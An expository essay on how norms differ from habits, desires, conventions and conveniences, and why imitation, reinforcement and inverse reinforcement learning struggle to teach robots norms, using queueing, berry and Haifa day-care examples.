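# Learning norms and learning behaviour: how habits, desires and conventions are mistaken for norms

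## How a norm differs from a habit, a desire, a convention and a convenience

Social norms are a community's rules about what its members must do, must not do and may do. Every newcomer, whether a child, an immigrant or a robot, has to learn them mostly by watching, because people seldom put them on signs or say them aloud. But watching can mislead a newcomer, because people share many behaviours and only some of them are required by others.

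Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, illustrate the difference between a norm and a common behaviour with a beach on a warm summer day, where many people are eating ice cream and many are standing in line at the ice-cream stand. An observer who only counted people might find the two behaviours equally common, but a norm governs only the queuing. Nobody owes it to the others on the beach to eat ice cream, while someone who skips the line can expect a scolding.

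Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform (or not to perform) an action in a given context, provided that two conditions hold. Enough individuals in the community must follow the instruction, which they call prevalence, and enough of them must demand of each other that they follow it, which they call normative demand. "Action" includes omissions and mental acts as well as visible movements. The definition doesn't specify how many people are "enough."

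A norm differs from a habit, a desire, a convention and a convenience mainly in that people demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't ask it of each other, so it is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because people do expect it of each other. A norm must also be widely followed, so a rule that everybody preaches and hardly anybody keeps doesn't meet the definition.

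Malle and colleagues also distinguish between a norm's existence, an agent's representation of it, and the agent's compliance with it. A norm exists when people in the community meet the two conditions. An agent represents the norm when it knows that they meet them, and complies when it tries to follow the instruction because of that knowledge. A boy who knows the norm of queuing but pushes in represents the norm without complying with it. A dog on a lead may wait in an ice-cream line as patiently as its owner without complying with any norm, so identical behaviour doesn't show that both are following one.

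### Four regularities that are not norms

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, asks what would remain of the social world if only one person were left on earth. A broken chair would still stand in its corner, whatever anyone thought of it. The norm of telling the truth would be gone, because a norm needs people who collectively believe that it exists. That person might still brush their teeth, eat ice cream and walk upright, but driving on the right would lose its point, as would telling the truth.

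A habit is a behaviour that someone repeats because they have repeated it before, without any demand that they or anyone else do it. The stock example is reading a newspaper at breakfast. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, write that many people acquire a habit within a couple of weeks of daily repetition, and that the behaviour then gradually depends less on the goal it once served. That is why information about a habit's bad effects does so little to change it. If something blocks the habit, say because the newspaper no longer arrives, the person only has to think about what to do instead, and nobody else need notice. A habit remains a habit even when many people share it. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives the example of tooth-brushing, which people do each morning whether or not they expect others to.

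A desire is what an agent wants for itself. Many people on the beach want ice cream because the weather is hot. If half of them stopped wanting it, the others would have no reason to stop eating it.

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each person follows it because the others do. Driving on the right is the usual example. Driving on the left would work just as well, but drivers keep right because oncoming drivers do.

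A physical convenience is a regularity that bodies or surroundings produce. Malle and colleagues mention walking upright, which suits human anatomy and which nobody had to prescribe. Wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh is another example. Bicchieri counts it as a collective habit, because she wants to contrast behaviour that depends on other people with behaviour that does not. But the cold explains it better than repetition does, since someone who moved to Pittsburgh last week will wear a coat too.

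What would happen to each behaviour if circumstances changed shows the differences more sharply than the definitions do.

| Behaviour | Others stop caring whether anyone does it | Others stop doing it | The surroundings change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing (norm) | The norm is gone, though some people may queue on from habit | Most people give up queueing; complaints may outlast the queue | With no crowd there is nothing to queue for; the rule applies again when the crowd returns |
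| Newspaper at breakfast (habit) | No change | No change | The habit breaks if the paper stops coming |
| Eating ice cream (desire) | No change | Little change | Fewer people want it on a cold day |
| Driving on the right (convention) | No change while the others still keep right | Everyone has reason to switch sides | On an empty track either side will do |
| Wearing a winter coat (convenience) | No change | No change | The coats come off in spring |

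Mellema and colleagues hold that several kinds of social rule can govern the same behaviour at once, and that one kind can grow out of another. They describe a pedestrian street where people at first keep right out of habit. Once nearly everyone does so, keeping right also prevents collisions, and it becomes a convention. Later, people may come to think it the proper way to walk, which makes it a social norm. A sign of this would be someone who keeps right in the middle of the night with no one else about. That sign is weaker than it looks, because an empty street rules out coordination as the reason but not habit.

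### Hart, Lewis and Bicchieri

Philosophers worked on these distinctions long before anyone wanted to build them into robots. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against John Austin, who had explained law by a population's habit of obeying a sovereign and by the sovereign's threats. In the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, Hart imagines a community whose members regularly obey a ruler called Rex. He points out that saying this population has a habit of obedience means only that most people's separate habits converge, as they might on going to the tavern on Saturday nights. Segatti draws out the objection that a theory made of habits and threats cannot distinguish people who merely behave alike from people who comply with a rule, and that it reduces the inner side of an obligation to a feeling of compulsion.

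Hart's account adds an attitude to the behaviour. According to *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022), a social rule exists if enough members of a population regularly do something and enough of them take "the internal point of view" toward the pattern, meaning that they accept it. In a society where men remove their hats indoors, this attitude becomes visible when one man keeps his hat on and others criticise him, regard each other's criticism as justified, and use words such as "ought" and "should".

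This definition is close to prevalence plus demand, and Geoffrey Warnock and other critics noticed a gap in it. In cricket, fielders tend to move in near the batsman when a slow bowler is bowling. They also think they ought to, and may well reproach a teammate who hangs back. But they move in because it is good tactics, and no rule requires it. The example is also a problem for the definition of Malle and colleagues, because the fielders do demand this of one another. A definition based on demand must distinguish "you owe it to us" from "you would be foolish not to".

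David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains his starting point with two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't mind which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they arrive at the same restaurant and 0 otherwise. There are two stable outcomes, both at Luigi's or both at Fabio's. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by going elsewhere alone.

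On Lewis's definition, a regularity R in a recurring situation is a convention in a population when all of the following hold and it is common knowledge that they do:

1. everyone in the population follows R;
2. each person expects all the others to follow it too;
3. people's preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike;
4. everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
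5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, provided that at least all but one conformed to R′.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to allow for exceptions. The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, which distinguishes driving on the right from sleeping. All people sleep, but there is no alternative they might have settled on instead. Philosophers have since attacked nearly every part of this definition. According to O'Connor (2026), in *Convention for One Thought*, later work has kept the core idea that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups.

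Social norms in Bicchieri's sense apply to a different kind of situation, in which each person is tempted to do something that leaves everybody worse off. *The Rules We Live By* analyses them in terms of two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do, and normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one is obliged to do. Bicchieri explicitly sets aside the merely prudent "ought", a distinction needed in the case of the cricketers. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and have a conditional preference to follow it, which means that they prefer to conform if they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to. For some people, the second belief has to include the possibility of sanctions. Without these beliefs, people no longer prefer to conform. Bicchieri gives the example of an employee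 who thinks pay should reflect education but will not even ask for this if the co-workers go by seniority.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the conditional preference changes a player's ranking of outcomes. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Writing a player's own move first, a player who cares only about these payoffs ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD, and so defects whatever the other does. For a player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose two expectations are in place, the ranking becomes CC > DD > DC > CD, so defecting against a cooperator drops from first place to third. If both players rank the outcomes this way, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each expects. This fits the familiar experimental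 finding that cooperation in repeated games of this sort starts high and falls steeply once a few players defect.

Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically, and treats the expectations and preferences as dispositions that may become apparent only when something disturbs them. For example, a person who tells the truth without thinking about it may learn that everyone around them lies, and then discover that their own honesty was conditional.

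### Where the accounts disagree

Philosophers dispute whether conventions are themselves norms. The five clauses of Lewis's definition contain no "ought", and Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor criticise him for this. If there is a convention about how far apart people stand when they talk, it seems natural to say that they *should* stand that far apart. Lewis anticipated this objection. He argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against everyone's preferences, including their own, and others will tend to reproach or distrust them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could keep up a convention of Lewis's kind without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it.

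Bicchieri expects a convention to turn into a full social norm when breaching it harms other people. A trader on the floor of a stock exchange who invents private hand signals loses a deal, but the other traders have no reason to mind. In a similar example from Bicchieri, strangers greet each other in one of three ways, and each gets a payoff of 1 while everyone uses the same greeting. If one person uses a different greeting, that person gets 0 and the rest get 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. The community has no reason to add a punishment to that person's loss. A reckless driver, by contrast, hurts other people, and they blame the driver.

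On this reasoning, driving on the right, a standard example of a convention, is also a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists it among the social rules it calls norms. It also fits the definition of Malle and colleagues, since drivers keep to the right and demand it of each other. The rule can be both a convention, which is why it could as well have been to drive on the left, and a norm, which is why other drivers get angry when someone breaks it.

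Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a norm requires sanctions. Bicchieri reports that social scientists commonly understand a norm as a behaviour that a group approves or disapproves of *and* enforces by sanctions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that legal order depends on ordinary members of a group being willing to punish breaches together. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition. They grant that breaches of a norm often bring criticism, exclusion or punishment, but hold that it would still be a norm if the community had never needed any of these to uphold it. Bicchieri's own definition falls between these views, since it makes sanctions a condition only for the people who need them.

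Whether sanctions are part of what a norm is matters to anyone who learns norms by watching. If they are, a rule that nobody ever punishes anyone for breaking isn't a norm. If they are only a common result of demand, the absence of punishment may just mean that everyone follows the rule.

Definitions of a norm also differ on how many people must follow it. Malle and colleagues require that enough people do. Bicchieri allows a norm to exist while nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it given the right expectations. Her example is the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and then claim repayment, and they hunted alone and in secret to escape the duty to share. An observer would have seen very little reciprocity, but the Ik would have had no reason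 to hide what they were doing unless a norm of reciprocity was in force.

### Two ways to train an agent on behaviour

These distinctions arise for artificial agents through their training. A trained agent acts on a policy, which maps situations to actions. If a delivery robot comes to an ice-cream stand with nine people in front of it, its policy might assign one probability to joining the end of the line, another to driving up to the counter and another to leaving.

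Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of what people did in many situations. An algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the policy until it gives high probability to those actions. The algorithm does this by raising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to a in s. If the recordings show people going to the end of the line, the robot will learn to go there too.

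Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The agent tries actions and receives a number after each one, positive for a reward and negative for a penalty, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The numbers can come from the task, such as a reward for every ice cream delivered, or from people's approval and disapproval, so that a scolding at the counter counts as a penalty. After enough scoldings, this robot, too, goes to the end of the line. Malle and colleagues would not want a robot to learn how to behave by trial and error among real people, and they suspect that building a virtual world for this training may be as hard as building the norms in from the start.

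A third method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses observed behaviour to estimate the rewards that would make that behaviour the best choice. The agent then pursues those rewards. Malle and colleagues accept that all these methods can produce appropriate behaviour, but deny that any of them, as usually applied, teaches an agent a norm.

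## Why behaviour and sanctions do not reveal which of these is at work

A robot that has learned to go to the end of the line at an ice-cream stand has stored, in some form, that this is the best thing to do there. Whichever of the three training methods was used, the stored information does not include why people queue. They may demand it of each other, enjoy the wait, or queue from habit, or a railing may leave them no other way to the counter. The robot could end up with the same policy in all four cases.

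Malle and colleagues conclude that such a robot cannot state a norm, because it could report only that queueing is the best action in this context. They add that it cannot distinguish a norm from a desire, a habit or a convenient movement, because it stores the same thing for each, and that it cannot notice when two norms conflict. Suppose a child faints at the counter, and the quickest way to help leads past everybody in the line. Depending on its training, the robot may or may not go past them, but it has no requirements to weigh against each other and no way to explain itself to the people it pushes aside.

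The argument makes two claims. First, a policy or a table of values has no place to record the reason behind an action, however much the agent has seen. Second, even an observer with a perfect memory often cannot determine that reason from what people do and what they punish. A better format for storing norms would solve only the first problem.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into instruction, behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval. Instruction is the most direct. A newcomer who hears "Everybody here is making a donation" even learns how many people follow the norm. But people seldom give such instructions, and those they give leave out most of what a robot would need. "Wait your turn" doesn't specify where the line begins, or whether a customer who comes back for a spoon has to join it again.

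Behaviour is much more plentiful than sanctions. A visitor to a cafeteria can look around and work out whether guests clear their own dishes. Such observation works for things people must do, but much less well for things they must not do, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an onlooker could see. On an ordinary day at the beach, nobody takes a stranger's ice cream and nobody recites the alphabet backwards. Only the first is forbidden, but an observer who sees neither cannot tell that from behaviour alone.

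Malle and colleagues suggest that uniform behaviour is a clue to a norm. People wait in line in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways, so a norm is more likely to be behind the waiting. The clue is weak, however, because people also behave alike when railings guide them or when their bodies are built for it, as with walking upright, which is about as uniform as behaviour gets.

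The consequences of a behaviour can help an observer identify a norm when the behaviour alone does not. A behaviour that disadvantages the person who does it suggests a norm, as waiting does at the stand, where everybody would rather order at once. So does a behaviour that benefits others, such as tipping or holding a door open. A rare behaviour that harms others, such as taking someone's ice cream, suggests that somebody has just broken a prohibition. To use this evidence, an observer has to know what the person wanted, what else they could have done, and how that would have turned out for everyone concerned. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this. Even an observer who could do it would make mistakes, because a person on a diet who walks past the stand also gives up something they want, but not because of a norm.

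Disapproval is the clearest sign of a norm. When someone scolds a queue-jumper, the queue-jumper and any bystanders learn that there is a prohibition, and the sharpness of the scolding indicates how strongly people hold to it. But a learner gets this evidence only when it breaks the rule or sees someone else break it, which is an undesirable way to learn. Approval is rarer, because people praise those who do more than a norm requires and seldom those who merely keep it, for example by standing in line. Disapproval is also less common in communities that keep their norms well, which are the communities where one would want to raise a robot. A learner that observes both behaviour and sanctions can therefore still miss a prohibition that everyone obeys, because nobody does the forbidden thing and nobody is scolded for it.

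### How much a sighting is worth

The following calculation is illustrative and its numbers are invented. An observer considers two explanations for the queue at an ice-cream stand. Either people demand queueing of each other, or they simply like it, because the line runs through the only shade on the beach. If it is a norm, a customer queues with probability 0.95; if it is a desire, with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, each customer who queues multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by

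0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.056.

Observing ten such customers, each deciding independently, multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 1.056¹⁰, or about 1.7. An observer who began with even odds would now give the norm a probability of 63%, which is too low to conclude that it exists.

Then a customer arrives who has a bus to catch. This customer queues with probability 0.8 if there is a norm, but only 0.1 if people just like the shade, because someone in a hurry has no time to enjoy it. The customer queues, so the odds in favour of the norm rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The observer would have needed 39 ordinary customers to raise the odds as much.

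How strongly a hurried customer's queueing supports a norm depends on the rival explanation. If habit would lead a hurried person to queue with probability 0.7, the observation favours a norm over habit by a factor of only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. If a railing blocks every other way to the counter, everyone who wants ice cream will queue, and the factor of 0.8 / 1.0 slightly favours the railing. To distinguish a norm from a habit, the observer would do better to watch how the other customers react when somebody fails to queue.

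### A forbidden berry

A second illustrative example concerns sanctions and the storage of what an agent learns from them. An agent gets a reward of 1 from eating a sweet berry. Its community forbids the berry, and its members punish 80% of those who eat one, at a cost of 3 to the eater. On average, eating the berry is worth

1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4.

Another berry is perfectly legal but tastes so bad that eating it is worth −1.4. A reinforcement learner that keeps one average value per action will store −1.4 for both berries and avoid both. The two come apart when circumstances change:

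| Change | Value of the forbidden berry | Value of the bad-tasting berry |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Nobody is there to punish | 1 | −1.4 |
| The community punishes only 20% of eaters | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| The agent moves to a community without the rule | 1 | −1.4 |
| A cook makes both berries taste equally sweet | −1.4 | 1 |

In each of the last four cases, the stored −1.4 is wrong for one of the berries. The agent could discover this only by trying the berries again, which it is not inclined to do.

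An agent that stored the taste, the chance of punishment and its severity separately would cope better, since it could recalculate the value when one of them changed. But it would still have learned only the consequences of eating the berry. It would start eating as soon as the chance of punishment fell below one in three, even if everyone else still avoided the berry and demanded that others do so. The norm would be as much in force as before by Malle and colleagues' definition. An agent that complied with it would leave the berry alone because of that demand, not because of the chance of punishment.

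### The rewards behind a behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what people are after from what they do, does not solve this problem, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every action makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever people do. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. People may actually be pursuing a different reward from the one this heuristic selects.

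Mathematicians have since worked out exactly how much remains open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that usually picks the better action but sometimes picks a worse one, and does so less often the worse it is. They suppose that an observer knows the probability π(a | s) of every action a in every situation s. The observer may still pick any function v that assigns a number to each situation, and the reward

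f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

will produce exactly the observed policy. Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over all such situations. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step relative to the present one, and λ measures how random the choices are. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. They correspond to the long-run value of being in each situation. The basic difficulty, according to Cao and colleagues, is to tell immediate rewards from later ones.

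For norms, this can be the difference between minding an act and minding how other people respond to it. Suppose a customer can either queue or push in. After queueing, the customer goes home; after pushing in, the customer faces glares from the others for one step and then goes home. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. In one version, the customer dislikes pushing in, so the act has a reward of −1.8 and the glares have a reward of 0. In another, the act has a reward of 0 and the glares have a reward of −2, which counts as −1.8 at the moment of choice because the glares come one step later. The customer pushes in 14% of the time in both versions, so observing this behaviour, for however long, would not show which version is true.

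Cao and colleagues prove that more varied data can remove the ambiguity. An observer who sees behaviour under the same rewards but with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can work out the rewards up to a constant. In the example, either change separates the two explanations. A less patient customer, with γ = 0.5, still pushes in 14% of the time if the act itself is the problem, but 27% of the time if only the glares are. At a stand where nobody would glare, the figures are 14% and 50%.

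Without such data, researchers have to make assumptions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, compares two of them. Econometricians fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor was replacement, and its cost was taken as given. Some machine-learning researchers instead assume that rewards depend on the situation but not on the action. Kang shows that this second assumption removes the ambiguity only under further conditions, including that each action's outcome is certain and that training reaches its exact optimum.

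The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about the customer at the stand. If the observer sets the rewards of queueing and of going home at zero, the negative reward must come from the act of pushing in. If rewards can depend only on the situation, it must come from the glares. The data are the same in both cases, so whether the customer appears to have a conscience depends on which assumption the observer makes.

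All this theory also assumes that people occasionally try every available action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that rewards for events that have no chance of occurring can change freely without affecting behaviour. An observer who never sees anyone enter a room cannot learn from this whether the room is forbidden, dull or locked.

Even if an observer could identify a person's rewards exactly, the observer still wouldn't know whether the person was following a norm. Suppose the observer established that pushing in, and not the glares, has a reward of −1.8 for this customer. The customer might feel bound by a rule or might just find pushing in unpleasant. A reward describes what matters to one agent, whereas a norm also involves what others demand. Malle and colleagues similarly write that inverse reinforcement learning, without additions, cannot distinguish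 actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community, or recognise that a norm holds for some people and not for others. For example, a robot that watched a classroom would infer that the teacher keeps violating the norms that the students follow.

### Separating goals from constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning comes closer to the problem, because it separates what people want from what limits them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an agent that looks for the shortest path across a grid. The agent first plans a direct path to the goal, but an expert took a detour. The algorithm infers that the part of the direct path the expert never visited is off limits, and the agent plans again. These two steps repeat until the agent's path matches the expert's.

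Methods that infer constraints from an expert's demonstrations use evidence of forgone benefits, which Malle and colleagues judged to be beyond the algorithms of 2019. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) describes the constraints as ruling out highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but did not. But detecting such a sacrifice requires information about what the expert was trying to achieve. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations, and that the algorithms avoid this problem by assuming that the rewards are known.

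Something has to be assumed because a norm and a desire can lead to the same behaviour. In the usual formulation, an agent maximises its expected reward r while keeping an expected cost c below some limit. Liu and colleagues show that, for a suitable weight w, this amounts to maximising r − wc. An agent that respects a limit on walking across the dunes may therefore behave exactly like one that has no such limit but dislikes walking across them with strength w.

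In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine whether one might as well build the constraints into the reward. They find that doing so makes the learning problem simpler, but the result carries over less well to new environments. That fits the berry example, where a single number was enough until circumstances changed.

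Data from people with different goals can help rule out some explanations of their behaviour. If people on their way to the sea, the car park and the ice-cream stand all walk around the same patch of dune, their different goals are unlikely to explain the detour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method for learning constraints from several tasks. An inner step trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint, and an outer step revises that estimate to separate the places this policy visits from those the expert visits. But the method still requires the reward function to be given in advance. A shared detour also does not establish that the walkers are following a norm, since they might all be avoiding thorns in that patch of dune.

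Learned constraints also combine what the demonstrator had to avoid with what the demonstrator's vehicle or body could do. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, methods that learn constraints from demonstrations recover all the states from which failure is inevitable, including those where it has not yet happened. For a car approaching a wall, these are all the positions and speeds at which the driver can no longer brake in time. The set begins further from the wall for a heavy lorry than for a small car, so a constraint learned from one vehicle does not simply carry over to a robot that moves differently.

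Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with constraints when there are several objectives, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) deals with data that contain no unsafe behaviour, much like the data we would have if everyone obeyed a prohibition. The survey by Liu and colleagues also covers methods that infer rewards and constraints together, but 14 of the 18 algorithms in its summary table learn from a single agent. A constraint that one agent respects may be a cliff edge, a private resolution or a rule, and what others demand matters only if it is a rule.

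### A fine in Haifa

A reinforcement learner treats every sanction as negative reward, but people may not. A field experiment suggests that a sanction can even lead people to treat an obligation as something they can pay to get out of. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. The contract didn't mention any consequences for lateness.

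For four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only recorded how many parents came late. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, selected at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) for a delay of ten minutes or more. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres served as a control group. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation, and the recording went on for another four weeks. The average number of late arrivals per centre and week was as follows:

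| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Under the ten-shekel fine, parents' lateness climbed for several weeks, roughly doubled, and stayed high after the fine ended. An agent that knew only costs and benefits would have subtracted ten shekels from the value of being late, and so would have come late less often.

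Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In one, which relies on a norm, parents at first saw the teacher who stayed behind as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse that generosity. The fine turned the extra time into a service with a price, and people may buy as much of a service as they like. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they admit that three norms for three facts is not an elegant theory.

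The other explanation does not require a norm of restraint. Parents did not know how a manager would respond if they were late too often, and she might have excluded the child. When the fine was introduced, they inferred that they would face nothing worse. They tested this over the next few weeks, found it confirmed, and still knew it after the fine ended. On this account, the parents who came on time in January did so only out of caution about how the manager might respond. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that their data cannot refute either explanation.

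"A Fine Is a Price" cites another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini to support the idea that a payment changes how people see a situation. Everyone in it received 60 shekels for taking part and answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Some groups were offered an additional 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, and one group was offered no bonus. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worst, below even the group offered no bonus. This makes a change of perception more plausible, but it doesn't show which change took place among the parents who were fined for collecting their children late from daycare.

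Some economists have doubted the day-care result. Econlib quotes Ariel Rubinstein, who found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres over 18 weeks, with some changes Rubinstein had suggested and records for each family. Lateness again rose in the centres with the fine, and it was higher still after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before the fine. In later survey experiments, however, people who only imagined such a centre expected a fine to make them more punctual. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would work.

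### Learners with more to go on

The 2019 argument plainly holds for an agent that has only a table of values, or a policy that covers a few coarse situations. It is less secure when the policy's input includes details such as who is watching, which community the agent is in and how others have reacted before. Training can then produce an agent that leaves the berry alone among people who forbid it and eats it elsewhere. Someone who defines norms by behaviour alone may ask what this agent lacks, since it responds to the circumstances that distinguish a forbidden berry from one that tastes bad.

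Malle and colleagues could reply that the agent still cannot explain what it does or tell people which of two conflicting requirements it set aside. That is a serious shortcoming in a robot that works with people, though less so in one that only has to stay out of their way. The agent also needs training examples for each new kind of circumstance, whereas someone who knows why people avoid the berry can often work out what will happen in one that has never come up.

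A learner with a rich prior, meaning a set of explanations it considers possible before it sees any data, can learn more by watching. The hurried customer was strong evidence for a norm only because the observer already had the idea of a norm and some notion of what it would lead people to do. Bayesian agents that infer explicit rules from behaviour start from such a set. Malle and colleagues mention algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that learn explicit norms from observed behaviour and can recognise conflicts between them. The criticism by Malle and colleagues is therefore compatible with learning norms by observation, provided the designer supplies the form a norm takes. But an explanation the designer omits can mislead the learner. An observer who never thought of habit would treat a hurried customer's routine as 8 to 1 evidence for a norm.

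Language gives a learner evidence that an onlooker lacks. People may rarely give instructions on the beach, but they write a great deal about what others must and mustn't do, in etiquette guides, court judgments and complaints about queue-jumpers. A system trained on text can read about a prohibition that it would never see anyone break. It can also state a norm, although models that report their own training raise the separate question of whether such statements are accurate.

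An agent that can intervene doesn't have to wait for a revealing case, such as a customer with a bus to catch. It can take away the railing, or see what people do when the shade has moved. This is a practical counterpart to Cao and colleagues' finding that rewards can be identified from behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Malle and colleagues object to robots that learn norms by breaking them, but want robots to ask questions, as travellers ask the locals. They recommend a hybrid approach, in which designers build in a starting set of norms and the robot then revises it through instruction, observation, people's reactions and requests for advice.

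Experiments and interviews may also fail to show whether people are following a norm. In Haifa, the researchers introduced a sanction, withdrew it and used a control group, but they still could not tell whether a norm or caution had kept the parents punctual. Asking the parents might not have settled the question either, if they were like Bicchieri's truth-teller, who does not discover that their honesty is conditional until they are among liars.

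## What a representation of a norm would need to contain

Suppose the robot at the ice-cream stand has learned, from a sign or a scolding, that people there require each other to queue. It still has to store this norm in a form it can use to plan, predict what other people will do, notice when someone breaks the norm, and answer a customer who asks why it is standing there. The table lists the parts that a record of the queueing norm would need.

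| Part | What the robot would store | What a robot without it would get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Required | It buys an ice cream it has no use for, because it mistakes "may" for "must" |
| Action | Joining the end of the line and waiting | It waits patiently beside the line, and nobody knows whether it is in it |
| Context | People are waiting for service | It queues behind two people who are looking at the sea |
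| Community and role | Customers on this beach, but not staff | It reproaches the ice-cream seller for walking straight to the counter |
| Prevalence | Nearly everyone does it | It expects an orderly line where people preach queueing and don't practise it |
| Demand | Strong | It treats pushing in as no worse than forgetting to say good morning |
| Links to other norms | Gives way to helping someone in danger | It waits its turn while a child lies unconscious at the counter |
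| Evidence | One sign, two scoldings | It cannot judge whether a stranger's "nobody queues here" should change its mind |

Most of these parts come from Malle and colleagues, who treat a person's role as part of the context. They do not list a record of evidence separately, but they want robots to keep revising their norms, and a robot can hardly do that without some memory of the evidence for its current norms.

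### Type and context

Malle and colleagues give the three types of norm different roles in a robot's planning. A requirement gives the robot a new goal, whose priority depends on how strongly people demand it. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal by forbidden means. Because checking every conceivable step against every prohibition would soon take too much computation, Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot plan mainly from the requirements of its current context and ask somebody when a goal isn't among those requirements.

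A representation of a norm would need to include the context in which the norm applies. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. The method probably inflates this figure. Someone who looks at a picture of a library will think of keeping quiet but is unlikely to mention telling the truth, even though that norm applies both there and on the jogging path.

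The obvious notation for a norm is a conditional, C → 𝔻(A), which means that if context C holds, action A has the status 𝔻 (required, forbidden or permitted). But in classical logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. On an empty beach, "if people are waiting, you must stand on your head" would count as true. Malle and colleagues mention that the conditional has unattractive properties for reasoning about duties, and offer 𝔻(A, C) as an alternative, which relates the action to the context directly. They let 𝔻 take any value from 0 (forbidden) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (required). With invented values, a robot's entries for the beach might be:

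- 𝔻(join the end of the line, people are waiting) = 0.9
- 𝔻(buy an ice cream, at the stand) = 0.5
- 𝔻(push in, people are waiting) = 0.1

### What gets lost on a single scale

The values between the three fixed points represent degrees of demand. English has phrases for many of these degrees, from "it is suggested" to "it is required" and from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden". In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, people largely agreed on the order of these phrases.

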